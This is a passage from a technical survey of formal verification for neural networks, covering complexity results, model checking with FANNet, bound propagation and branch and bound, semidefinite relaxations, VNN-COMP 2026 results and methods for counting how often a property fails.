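If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. If all three are 0, y is 0. A term such as "not c" becomes 1 − c. The network adds up y for all n clauses, so its output can reach n if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

One detail needs care, because a network's inputs can be fractions. If every input were 0.5, every clause would count as true. *Reluplex* tries to rule this out by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0 and so passes. A different condition repairs the proof:

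ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5

The left side is the distance between x and 0.5, so only 0 and 1 satisfy it.

This construction shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, so deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks are not built to encode 3-SAT instances, so a method can still be fast on many of them.

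Networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid are harder to verify in theory. Naseer notes that the general theory of the functions they use is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question in it. Early solvers approximated the sigmoid with straight line segments, so their encodings were not exact.

### Binarised networks

A plain SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". It is a poor match for most networks because it would have to carry out every multiplication bit by bit. It does suit binarised networks, whose weights and hidden values are all +1 or −1. Developers use these networks mainly to save power and memory on small devices.

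A binarised unit multiplies each input by its weight, which gives +1 if the two agree and −1 if they don't. The unit therefore only has to count agreements and compare the count with a threshold. Suppose it has three inputs and turns on if at least two agree with their weights. If a, b and c stand for "this input agrees", the condition is:

(a or b) and (a or c) and (b or c)

For units with many inputs, writing out every combination would take too many clauses. Naseer describes an encoding that avoids this by adding variables to keep a running count. The encoding is still exact and contains no arithmetic, so the solver can use all the techniques developed for logic puzzles. However, the problem can still take exponential time in the worst case, and the encoding does not help with networks that have ordinary weights.

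### Model checking with FANNet

Model checking was invented in the 1980s to verify hardware and software that pass through a series of states. The user describes the system as a graph, with labels for what is true in each state and arrows to the states that can follow. The model checker explores the graph and either proves a property, such as "the label 'error' never appears", or returns a path that violates it.

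A feed-forward network computes its output once and stops, so it has no such series of states. Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019), in *FANNet*, built the graph out of noise instead. From a starting state, there is an arrow for each possible combination of noise on the inputs, leading to a state labelled with the resulting class. With N combinations and C classes, the graph has

1 + N·C states.

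Two inputs that can each receive noise of 0 or 1 give four combinations, so a network with two classes needs 9 states.

FANNet first checks that the translated network classifies the test inputs correctly without noise. It then tries a large noise range and reduces it until the model checker finds no counterexample. To collect several counterexamples for one range, it excludes those already found and searches again. It then uses these counterexamples to study bias and input sensitivity.

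The first case study was a leukaemia classifier with layers of 6, 20 and 2 units. The network classified 32 of the 34 test samples correctly, and no noise up to ±11% changed any of those 32 answers. The noise had to be a whole-number percentage of each raw reading, so the result doesn't cover combinations such as +7.5% on one gene and −3.2% on another. *Reluplex* criticises an earlier method for the same reason, because a failure could lie between the points checked. Urban and Miné make the broader point that model checking is sound and complete only for the model it is given, which may not match the original system.

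Naseer compared the method with a MATLAB program that tried every noise combination, for ranges up to ±7%. The method was slower even on this tiny network, but the MATLAB program's running time grew faster as the range widened.

### Merging states

The state graph quickly becomes too large as the noise range increases. Naseer applied FANNet to a heart disease network with 622 parameters, adding noise to four of its inputs. At ±1%, each input has three noise values, which makes 81 combinations and 163 states. At ±10%, there are 388,963 states and about 150 billion transitions between them, and the analysis took more than 24 hours.

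*Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) introduced FANNet+, which represents noise as a symbol with an allowed range instead of listing every value. States with the same class then merge into one, leaving 1 + C states, where C is the number of classes. In the heart disease example, the state graph shrinks to 3 states and the analysis time falls from 24 hours to 15 seconds. The largest speed-up was about 8,000 times. FANNet+ could also analyse networks with about 80 times as many parameters as before.

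These speed-ups are relative to FANNet, which was slow because it listed every noise combination. The solver encodings earlier in this section avoid this by treating each input as a bounded variable. The model checker, nuXmv, relies on an SMT solver, and no path in the graph needs more than two states, so its ability to reason about time adds little. FANNet+ is best seen as a convenient way to run many related SMT queries on a small network. The largest networks it analysed were those of ACAS Xu, with 300 ReLUs each, compared with more than 100,000 for the mixed-integer verifier of 2017.

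Asking many related questions gives more information than a single yes or no. The heart disease network as a whole tolerates less than 1% noise, because its most fragile input determines that figure. But of the 36 patients in the results, 23 keep their classification at ±10% noise, while 5 already lose it at ±2%.

### Searching large input sets

The ACAS Xu safety properties cover much larger regions, and FANNet could not check them even in 24 hours. Naseer and colleagues first tried fixed points at regular intervals, but found no violations because the failures fell between the points. They then developed random input segmentation, which works as follows:

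1. Divide the range of each input into a few segments.
2. Choose one input to leave free over its whole range.
3. For every combination of segments of the other inputs, pick a random value in each segment and fix those inputs there.
4. Run the model checker on each case, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
5. Repeat with a different input left free.

In the small network with e = 0.51, only about 1% of the box violates the property. If x1 is free, the method finds a violation whatever the value of x2, because any x1 of at least 0.5 is enough. If x2 is free and x1 is fixed at random in the upper half of its range, the chance of finding a violation is only about 4%. Leaving each input free in turn therefore makes the method much more likely to find one.

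The method still covers very little of a large input set. For φ1, Naseer divided the five inputs into 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2 segments, giving 352 cases per network. Each case covers only a line through a five-dimensional box, so the 352 cases together cover none of its volume. The property may still fail almost anywhere else in the box, even if the model checker finds no counterexample on these lines.

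The dissertation nevertheless calls random input segmentation sound, because every point it examines belongs to the original input set and so every counterexample is real. Soundness normally concerns what a method proves, as *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines it. Random input segmentation is sound in that sense only trivially, because it never reports a proof. Naseer states that a search that finds no counterexample is inconclusive, so the procedure is a thorough search for failures.

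It worked well as a search for violations on ACAS Xu, finding one in every case where Reluplex or Marabou had, except where it ran out of time. It also returned a counterexample to φ4 for one network on which both solvers had reported proving the property. Naseer confirmed the counterexample using Marabou's Python interface. Either the two solvers were wrong, possibly because of rounding errors, or the tools checked slightly different problems, for instance by scaling the inputs differently.

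## Proving properties with bounds and case splits

A verifier can prove that m stays above 0 by finding a positive number that m provably never falls below. Finding such a bound takes much less computation than finding the smallest margin exactly. If a bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 competition combined these two steps.

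### Intervals

The simplest method is interval propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could take. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The upper limit does the reverse. A ReLU then turns the range from l to u into the range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). For the small network, this gives:

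x1 and x2 lie between −e and e

z1 and z2 lie between −2e and 2e

h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2e

m ≥ 1 − 4e

With e = 0.2, the guaranteed margin is 0.2, which proves the property, although the true worst-case margin is 0.6. With e = 0.3, the lower bound on the margin falls to −0.2, so the verifier must return "unknown", even though the true margin never drops below 0.4.

The bound is loose because the method treats h1 and h2 as unrelated. h1 reaches 2e only when x2 = e, and h2 only when x2 = −e, so no input can produce both. In a deep network, this error builds up from layer to layer. Interval propagation is still useful because it takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and more precise methods often start from the bounds it produces.

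### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. As in the exact encodings, only an undecided ReLU, with l below 0 and u above it, needs special treatment. Three straight lines enclose its output:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lines form a triangle that contains every possible pair of z and h, along with some impossible ones.

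A linear programming solver can handle all these triangles at once, but this is slow for large networks. CROWN, a method from 2018, and the closely related DeepPoly keep only one lower line per ReLU and work backwards from the output. On the small network, the calculation goes like this:

1. The margin is 1 − h1 − h2, so a lower limit on m needs upper limits on h1 and h2.
2. With l = −2e and u = 2e, the upper line becomes h ≤ z/2 + e.
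3. Substituting it for both units gives m ≥ 1 − 2e − (z1 + z2)/2.
4. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, this is m ≥ 1 − 2e − x1, and x1 is at most e.

The guaranteed margin is therefore 1 − 3e. It is tighter than the interval bound because x2 cancels out in the last step. With e = 0.3, the bound is 0.1, which proves the property. With e = 0.4, it is −0.2, so linear bounds fail to prove the property too. At the point (0.4, 0), for instance, the relaxation allows both hidden units to output 0.6, when they really output 0.4.

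Some verifiers use zonotopes instead, including PyRAT and CORA, which came third and sixth in the 2026 competition. A zonotope expresses each value as a constant plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. If x1 = e·a and x2 = e·b, then z1 = e·a + e·b and z2 = e·a − e·b, with no loss of precision. An undecided ReLU adds a noise term of its own:

h1 = z1/2 + e/2 + (e/2)·c

The second unit gets the same formula with z2 and another noise term. Their sum is at most 3e, so the guaranteed margin is again 1 − 3e.

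### Branch and bound

With e = 0.4, a verifier can complete the proof by splitting on the first ReLU:

- If z1 < 0, then h1 = 0. Since h2 is at most 0.8, m is at least 0.2, which proves this case.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1. The linear bound is still −0.2, so the verifier splits again, on the second ReLU.
  - If z2 < 0, then h2 = 0. Since h1 is at most 0.8, m is at least 0.2.
  - If z2 ≥ 0, then m = 1 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.2.

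The three cases that remain cover the whole box, so the property holds. Trying every combination would have taken four. The saving is much greater in a larger network, because closing a case early eliminates every combination below it. In an ACAS Xu network with 300 undecided ReLUs, closing one case after ten splits would eliminate 2^290 combinations.

The same procedure can find counterexamples. With e = 0.6, the margin in the last case is lowest at x1 = 0.6, which gives the earlier counterexample, (0.6, 0).

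The order of the splits greatly affects the running time. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two rules for choosing which ReLU to split next. One quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. The other takes the best few candidates from that estimate and computes bounds for them before choosing.

A verifier can also split the inputs. In the small network with e = 0.4, cutting the range of x1 at 0 and 0.2 is enough. Recalculating l and u for each of the three pieces gives margins of about 0.47, 0.28 and 0.04. Cutting x2 at 0 instead leaves a bound of about −0.07 in both halves, because x2 does not affect the worst case. Input splitting works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would create 2^784 boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

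### How alpha,beta-CROWN works

The verifier alpha,beta-CROWN combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound. It is named after α and β, two sets of adjustable numbers that tighten the bounds.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. For an undecided ReLU, h ≥ α·z holds for any α between 0 and 1. The slopes did not matter in the proofs above, which used only upper lines, but they would matter for proving that m never exceeds some maximum, because that requires a lower limit on h1 + h2. With e = 0.4, this limit is −0.8 when both slopes are 1, −0.4 when both are 0.5, and 0, the true minimum, when both are 0.

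A large network has a slope for every undecided ReLU, and the best value for each depends on the others. The verifier improves the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Every value it tries gives a valid bound, so it can stop at any point without losing soundness. It can also optimise the limits l and u for the inner layers, so its bounds can be tighter than those of a linear programming solver with fixed limits.

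The β values account for the conditions that splitting imposes, which plain CROWN ignores. Suppose the verifier has split on both ReLUs and is considering the case where both are on. Then z1 and z2 are both at least 0, and h1 + h2 = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so x1 cannot be negative. Plain CROWN still minimises 2·x1 over the whole box and returns −0.8, which is worse than the bound of 0 available before the split. No ReLUs are left to split, so branch and bound with plain CROWN is incomplete unless another method checks such cases.

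Wang and colleagues add the missing conditions to the formula itself:

h1 + h2 ≥ z1 + z2 − β1·z1 − β2·z2, with β1 and β2 at least 0.

Within this case the subtracted terms are never negative, so the right-hand side is still a valid lower bound. Raising both β values from 0 to 0.5 to 1 raises the minimum over the box from −0.8 to −0.4 to 0. Gradient ascent adjusts the β values along with the slopes. Optimising β also eliminates many cases that contain no inputs because their conditions contradict each other.

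Cutting planes, a later addition, are extra inequalities that every real input satisfies but the relaxation does not. One that works for the small network is

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + e.

The upper lines alone give only h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2e. Adding the cut raises the guaranteed margin from 1 − 3e to the exact value, 1 − 2e, without any splitting. BICCOS, one of the methods in alpha,beta-CROWN, infers new cuts from the branch-and-bound search.

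Most of these calculations are matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound a large batch of cases at once. Linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel this way. In tests on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that their method was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with a linear programming solver. For smaller networks, alpha,beta-CROWN can also pass its tight bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

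### The limit on bounding each ReLU separately

Better slopes and faster hardware cannot tighten every loose bound. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much verifiers of this type could still improve without splitting. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best possible bounds from the relaxation on networks for MNIST and CIFAR. Even those bounds did little to close the gap between the robustness existing verifiers could prove and the robustness estimated from attacks.

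The small network has the same problem. Solving the triangle relaxation exactly also gives 1 − 3e, so CROWN's bound is already the best this relaxation can give. The triangle is the tightest convex shape relating h to z for a single ReLU, but it ignores how z depends on the separate inputs.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit by using those inputs, while still treating one ReLU at a time. In the small network, two inequalities hold everywhere in the box:

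h1 ≤ x2 + e

h2 ≤ e − x2

Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2e, which yields the exact margin of 1 − 2e. A unit with many inputs has an enormous number of such inequalities, so a practical verifier has to search for the few that tighten the bound.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Another approach is to model several units jointly. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start by writing the ReLU without any cases:

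h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0

The last condition forces h to equal either 0 or z. It contains products of variables, so the method puts every product of two variables into a matrix and treats each entry as a new unknown, which makes all the conditions linear. The entries should also be products of a single list of numbers, but this is too hard to enforce. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of the variables, calculated from the matrix, is never negative.

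This is equivalent to replacing each number with a vector whose component along one fixed direction is the number's ordinary value. Under the constraints, the largest possible value of h1 is half the sum of z1's value and length. In the small network, the worst case occurs when x1 and x2 are perpendicular vectors of length e, with x1 along the fixed direction. Then z1 and z2 each have value e and length √2·e, so h1 + h2 is (1 + √2)·e. The guaranteed margin is about 1 − 2.41e, which is enough to prove the property at e = 0.4 without splitting.

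| Method, with no splits or cuts | Guaranteed margin | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4e | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Linear bounds | 1 − 3e | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 1 − (1 + √2)e | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| True worst case | 1 − 2e | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

For a single ReLU, the triangle bound is tighter than the semidefinite bound. The semidefinite bound's advantage comes from linking units together, and in networks with random weights this advantage grows with the number of inputs.

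Raghunathan and colleagues tested the semidefinite method on 1,000 MNIST images with noise of L∞ size 0.1. One of their networks had been trained only to resist attacks, not to make proofs easier. It misclassified 9% of the images, either before or after an attack. The semidefinite method failed to prove robustness on 18% of the images, while the linear programming relaxation failed on all of them. But the semidefinite method took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for linear programming.

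In August 2026, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues published *(DNN)^2*, which gives a way to solve the doubly non-negative relaxation, a tighter version of the semidefinite relaxation. The tighter version represents each ReLU input z as h − g, where h = ReLU(z) and g = ReLU(−z). Neither h nor g can be negative, so their products can't be either. The ordinary semidefinite relaxation allows the entries representing these products to be negative, while the doubly non-negative relaxation does not.

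The extra constraints make an already slow method slower. On a series of artificial networks, a standard solver ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 units each. Zhang and colleagues avoid storing the full matrix by writing it as the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose, which leaves far fewer unknowns. But the search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and the value there may not be a valid bound, so a second calculation has to confirm that the solution is the best overall.

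The method was tested on random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 10 units. Its result matched the exact answer in 95% of queries, and no wrong solution passed the confirmation step. However, that step still requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original, so the method cannot yet produce proofs for large networks. It is also unknown whether the relaxation stays this tight for larger, trained networks.

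So far, branch and bound with many quickly computed bounds has been more practical than computing one bound that takes much longer. Wang and colleagues stopped their branch-and-bound search early and still proved more images robust than a leading semidefinite verifier, in about a thousandth of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that an already tight relaxation needs no branching, so it avoids the exponential worst case of branching.

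### The 2026 competition

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. An instance is one network with one property and a time limit. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum total is 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha,beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
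| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner solved 94% of the instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, a new tool called Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. It scored within 3% of the winner, which was built on years of published research, and the organisers penalised none of its answers. The same group's older tool, nnenum, solved 1,378 instances and came eleventh, though it ran without a GPU and entered only about half of the benchmarks.

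Vibecheck's result shows that an AI system can now help a small team assemble a competitive verifier quickly. It is weaker evidence that AI can invent new verification methods, since most of the techniques Vibecheck uses were already published and its developers describe only the branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new".

SuperSimple is the organisers' deliberately basic baseline tool. It runs a standard gradient-based attack, then tries CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Finding violations was therefore mostly easy, and the advanced methods led mainly because they proved more of the properties that hold. Splitting doesn't account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

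Verification tools have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark. In 2017, Reluplex needed hours for some properties and timed out on others. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and alpha,beta-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the 2026 regular track was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and alpha,beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Those properties range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values. If only a few pixels can change slightly, most ReLUs never switch, so the network is nearly linear on that input set and easy to bound. These proofs do not mean that the tool could prove robustness to larger noise on the whole image.

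Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. The networks in the traffic sign benchmark are binarised and have at most 1.8 million parameters. Of the benchmark's 45 properties, alpha,beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

The number of undecided ReLUs is usually a better guide to how hard a proof will be. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 500 hidden units each. On a typical image, noise could switch 20% of the units in one network and 75% in the other. Linear programming failed to prove robustness for 22% of the images in the first network and 97% in the second.

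Rewriting a network can even make verification harder without changing its behaviour. For example, if a unit is always on and z ranges from 1 to 3, its output is simply z. The same output can be written as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which contains two undecided ReLUs. The ReluSplitter benchmark uses this idea of destabilising units to turn easier problems from past competitions into harder ones.

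### How benchmarks and time limits shape the totals

The total number of solved instances depends heavily on one benchmark. SafeNLP, which checks small sentence classifiers, supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances and 823 of the 1,551 that SuperSimple solved. Without it, SuperSimple's share of instances solved falls from 46% to 32%, while the winner's falls only from 94% to 91%.

The scores have the opposite problem, because every benchmark counts equally regardless of its size. Solving one instance adds about 8 points to a tool's score in the smallest benchmark, which has 12 instances, but less than 0.1 in SafeNLP. A tool can also score 100 without solving every instance, as long as no other tool did better.

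The people who propose benchmarks choose the instances and often remove the easy ones. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images for which plain CROWN can prove robustness. SuperSimple relies on CROWN for its proofs and, unsurprisingly, proved nothing on either benchmark. The winner's results of 80% and 88.5% on these benchmarks probably understate its performance on randomly chosen images. Another benchmark deliberately includes 18 instances that alpha,beta-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

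Results also depend on time limits, which proposers set for each instance. The rules cap the total for a benchmark at six hours. SafeNLP allows 20 seconds per instance, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark allows 100. An unsolved instance may need only a few more minutes, or it may be far beyond what the tool can solve. Developers can also choose their tool's settings for each benchmark, so someone using the tool on a new network should not expect the same success rate without some tuning.

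ACT's score on a benchmark of small vision transformers is hard to interpret. The tool reported proofs for all 200 instances, while alpha,beta-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly all instances for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition was unlikely to catch any incorrect ones. Because of this result, alpha,beta-CROWN lost 38.5 of the 56 points by which it missed a perfect score.

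## Computing how often a property fails

Knowing only whether a network violates a property doesn't help much in choosing between networks that all violate it. Reluplex, for example, found violations of φ2, the ACAS Xu property about distant and much slower intruders, in 35 of 36 networks. Later work found that 2.20% of the input set violates φ2 in one of these networks and 0.15% in another.

### What the probability refers to

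The failure probability of a property is

P(f(x) is not in Y), where x follows a chosen distribution over X.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the fraction of inputs for which the property fails, treating every input as equally likely. For the small network with e = 0.6, this is the failing area divided by the area of the box, which is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The property fails in a strip of area 0.12, where x1 is at least 0.5, and in two small triangles beside the strip, where x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 is at least 1. Each triangle has area 0.005, so the failing area is 0.13 and the violation rate is about 9.0%.

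For the same network and box, the failure probability depends on how the inputs are distributed. If both inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at the edges of the box, the probability drops to about 0.5%. Neither figure applies to an attacker, who can choose (0.6, 0) and succeed every time.

Naseer criticises methods that instead measure the share of the output range that violates the property, because they assume that the outputs are evenly spread. In the small network, the margin m ranges from −0.2 to 1, and a sixth of that range, or 16.7%, violates the property. This is nearly twice the true rate because the outputs are far from evenly spread, with a quarter of the box giving a margin of exactly 1.

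### Why counting is harder than searching

A verifier can show that a property fails by finding one counterexample, but computing how often it fails requires accounting for all of them. An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the solutions.

The 3-SAT construction described earlier also applies to counting. Each assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one input that makes the network's output reach n, so counting those inputs also counts the formula's solutions. Marzari and colleagues use this correspondence to show that exact counting is #P-complete when the inputs lie on a finite grid, as on a computer with limited precision. Computing a failure probability under other distributions is at least as hard.

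Approximate counting is also hard if the error must stay within a fixed percentage of the true count. Such a method would have to return zero when there are no failures and more than zero when there are any, so it would also solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a failure exists. Sampling avoids this problem by allowing a fixed absolute error, but then needs a great many samples to measure rare failures.

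### Model counting for binarised networks

If every input to a binarised network is a single bit, the number of possible input combinations is finite, and the violation rate is the number of combinations that violate the property divided by the total. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a tool that turns the network and the property into one logical formula and passes it to a model counter. A model counter is a program that counts a formula's solutions, which logicians call models.

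The encoding adds helper variables, some of which can be true or false without affecting the result. A plain counter would count the same input more than once, so NPAQ counts only the distinct settings of the input variables.

Exact counting would take too long, so the counter adds random parity conditions, each of which about half of the solutions satisfy. After 20 conditions, roughly one solution in a million is left, and a SAT solver can list the remaining ones. If it finds 50, the estimate is 50 × 2^20, or about 52 million. The user chooses an error parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ, and the guarantee is that

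true count / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ true count · (1 + ε)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Baluta and colleagues mostly used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. An estimate of 10% then means a true rate between 5.6% and 18%, with 80% confidence. In practice the estimates seem to be better than that. On three test formulas, reducing ε to 0.1 changed the counts by about 10% at most, but took between 11 and 26 times as long.

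NPAQ was tested on 84 networks with one to three hidden layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. It completed 97.1% of 1,056 counts within the 24-hour limit per count. Of the 31 that timed out, 27 involved the deepest type of network.

The robustness tests used handwritten digits reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, flipping up to two pixels caused an error in 11.1% of cases on average, and flipping five did so in 22.3%. Baluta and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with 16 versions trained to resist attack, and the ordinary network had fewer failures in 11 comparisons. Each count may be off by a factor of 1.8, so two counts must differ by a factor of more than 3.2 for the guarantee alone to show which is larger, and none of these differed by as much as 2. For flips of up to two pixels, a computer could easily have found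 the exact answer by trying all 5,051 variants of each image.

Trying every input is impossible in the other two applications, which have 2^96 and 2^66 possible inputs. The first concerns trojans, which an attacker plants by training the network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern, the trigger. In one network, the trojan worked on 77.7% of the test images with the trigger but on only 0.19% of all possible images with it. Baluta and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that success on a test set does not generalise. But 77.7% is probably the more useful figure, because nearly all possible images look like static, which an attacker has no reason to use.

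The fairness tests used networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. NPAQ counted how often the prediction changes when only the person's recorded gender changes. In one network, switching from female to male raised the predicted income for 9.1% of possible inputs and lowered it for 2.1%. In a deeper network, the same switch raised it for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%. These counts, too, give equal weight to every combination of attributes, including combinations that no real person has.

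### Probabilistic model checking

Naseer computed probabilities for an ordinary ReLU network by replacing FANNet's model checker with Storm, which is probabilistic. Each arrow in the state graph then has a probability, and Storm adds up the probabilities of all the noise combinations that leave the classification correct.

The test case was the leukaemia classifier, again with noise in whole percentages of each raw reading. The probability of a correct answer was exactly 1 up to ±11% noise, as the earlier yes-or-no analysis implied. With more noise, the probability fell gradually, and only for the rarer type of leukaemia. One of the five inputs was the least sensitive to positive noise but the most sensitive to negative noise.

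Naseer repeated the analysis with L1, L2 and L∞ noise on the normalised inputs. The network's tolerance was then below 0.01, the smallest step tested, and the differences between classes and between inputs were no longer visible. Naseer suggests this may be because the same normalised change is realistic for some readings and far too large for others. The result shows how much the choice of noise can affect a failure probability, but it comes from one very small network.

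### Cutting up the input set

Marzari and colleagues count violations in ordinary networks by using a verifier to check whether each region of the input set contains an input that violates the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. If no input violates the property, the region's violation rate is 0%. If none satisfies it, the rate is 100%. If the region contains both kinds of input, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half.

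This works with any complete verifier, but it has to call the verifier a great many times. For networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, an exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes with two inputs and did not finish in 24 hours with five or ten.

A faster version, CountingProVe, follows one random path through the cuts. It looks for some violations, cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. Once the region is small enough, it counts the remaining violations exactly and doubles that count for every cut. A single estimate can be far off, but the average over all possible paths is the true count, however poorly the cuts were placed. The estimate is therefore unlikely to be much too high. To get a lower bound, CountingProVe repeats the procedure 350 times, shrinks each estimate slightly and keeps the lowest. It gets an upper bound by counting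 the safe inputs in the same way.

Each bound holds with at least 99% confidence. For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe placed the violation rate for φ2 between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours.

### Branch and bound on probability

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute bounds that hold with certainty and can stop at any time. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

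1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Bound the margin in each box, using CROWN.
3. If the margin is always positive, add the box's probability to the safe total. If it is never positive, add it to the failing total.
4. Cut every other box in two.

The failure probability is at least the failing total and at most 1 minus the safe total. Suppose the first cuts in the small network are at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5:

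- For x1 ≤ 0, linear bounds give m ≥ 0.2, so 50% of the box is safe.
- For x1 ≥ 0.5, h1 + h2 is at least z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so m is at most 0 and 8.3% of the box fails.
- The strip in between is undecided.

The failure probability therefore lies between 8.3% and 50%. Another cut at x1 = 0.2 proves the part from 0 to 0.2 safe and lowers the upper bound to 33.3%. Further cuts bring the bounds closer to 9.0%, but the bounds never meet because rectangles can't exactly fill the two failing triangles.

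Boetius and colleagues ran the algorithm on a desktop computer without a GPU. The table gives its bounds on the violation rate for φ2 in three ACAS Xu networks, along with exact rates from an improved version of the counting method:

| | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
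| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

An hour was enough to rank all three networks, while the exact counts took much longer, even on faster hardware. Sampling can produce a tighter bound sooner, but without certainty. For network 4,9, a sampling method called ε-ProVe needed 20 seconds to find an upper bound of 0.73% with 99.9% confidence, while the certain bound was still 1.55% after a minute. The branch-and-bound method gave a tighter upper bound than ε-ProVe in less time on 13 of 36 networks.

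The same algorithm can check fairness requirements that compare two probabilities. One common rule requires the approval rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 0.8 times the rate for an advantaged group. If the algorithm shows that the first rate is at least 42% and the second is at most 50%, the ratio is at least 0.84 and the rule holds. If the true ratio were exactly 0.8, however, the bounds might never become tight enough to determine whether the rule holds.

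The method works with any input distribution that gives the probability of a box by a formula, even if some inputs are more likely than others. This includes Bayesian networks, which can represent how attributes such as age and education are related. Boetius and colleagues fitted one to US census data and checked fairness between the sexes for neural networks with ten hidden units. The check took less than 30 minutes with up to seven input variables but ran for more than an hour with eight.

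Widening a network with four inputs from 10 to 10,000 hidden units made little difference to the running time. However, the wider networks were no more accurate at this task, so the boundary between their classes may have been no more complicated. A large network with a complicated boundary could take much longer to analyze.

### Better cuts

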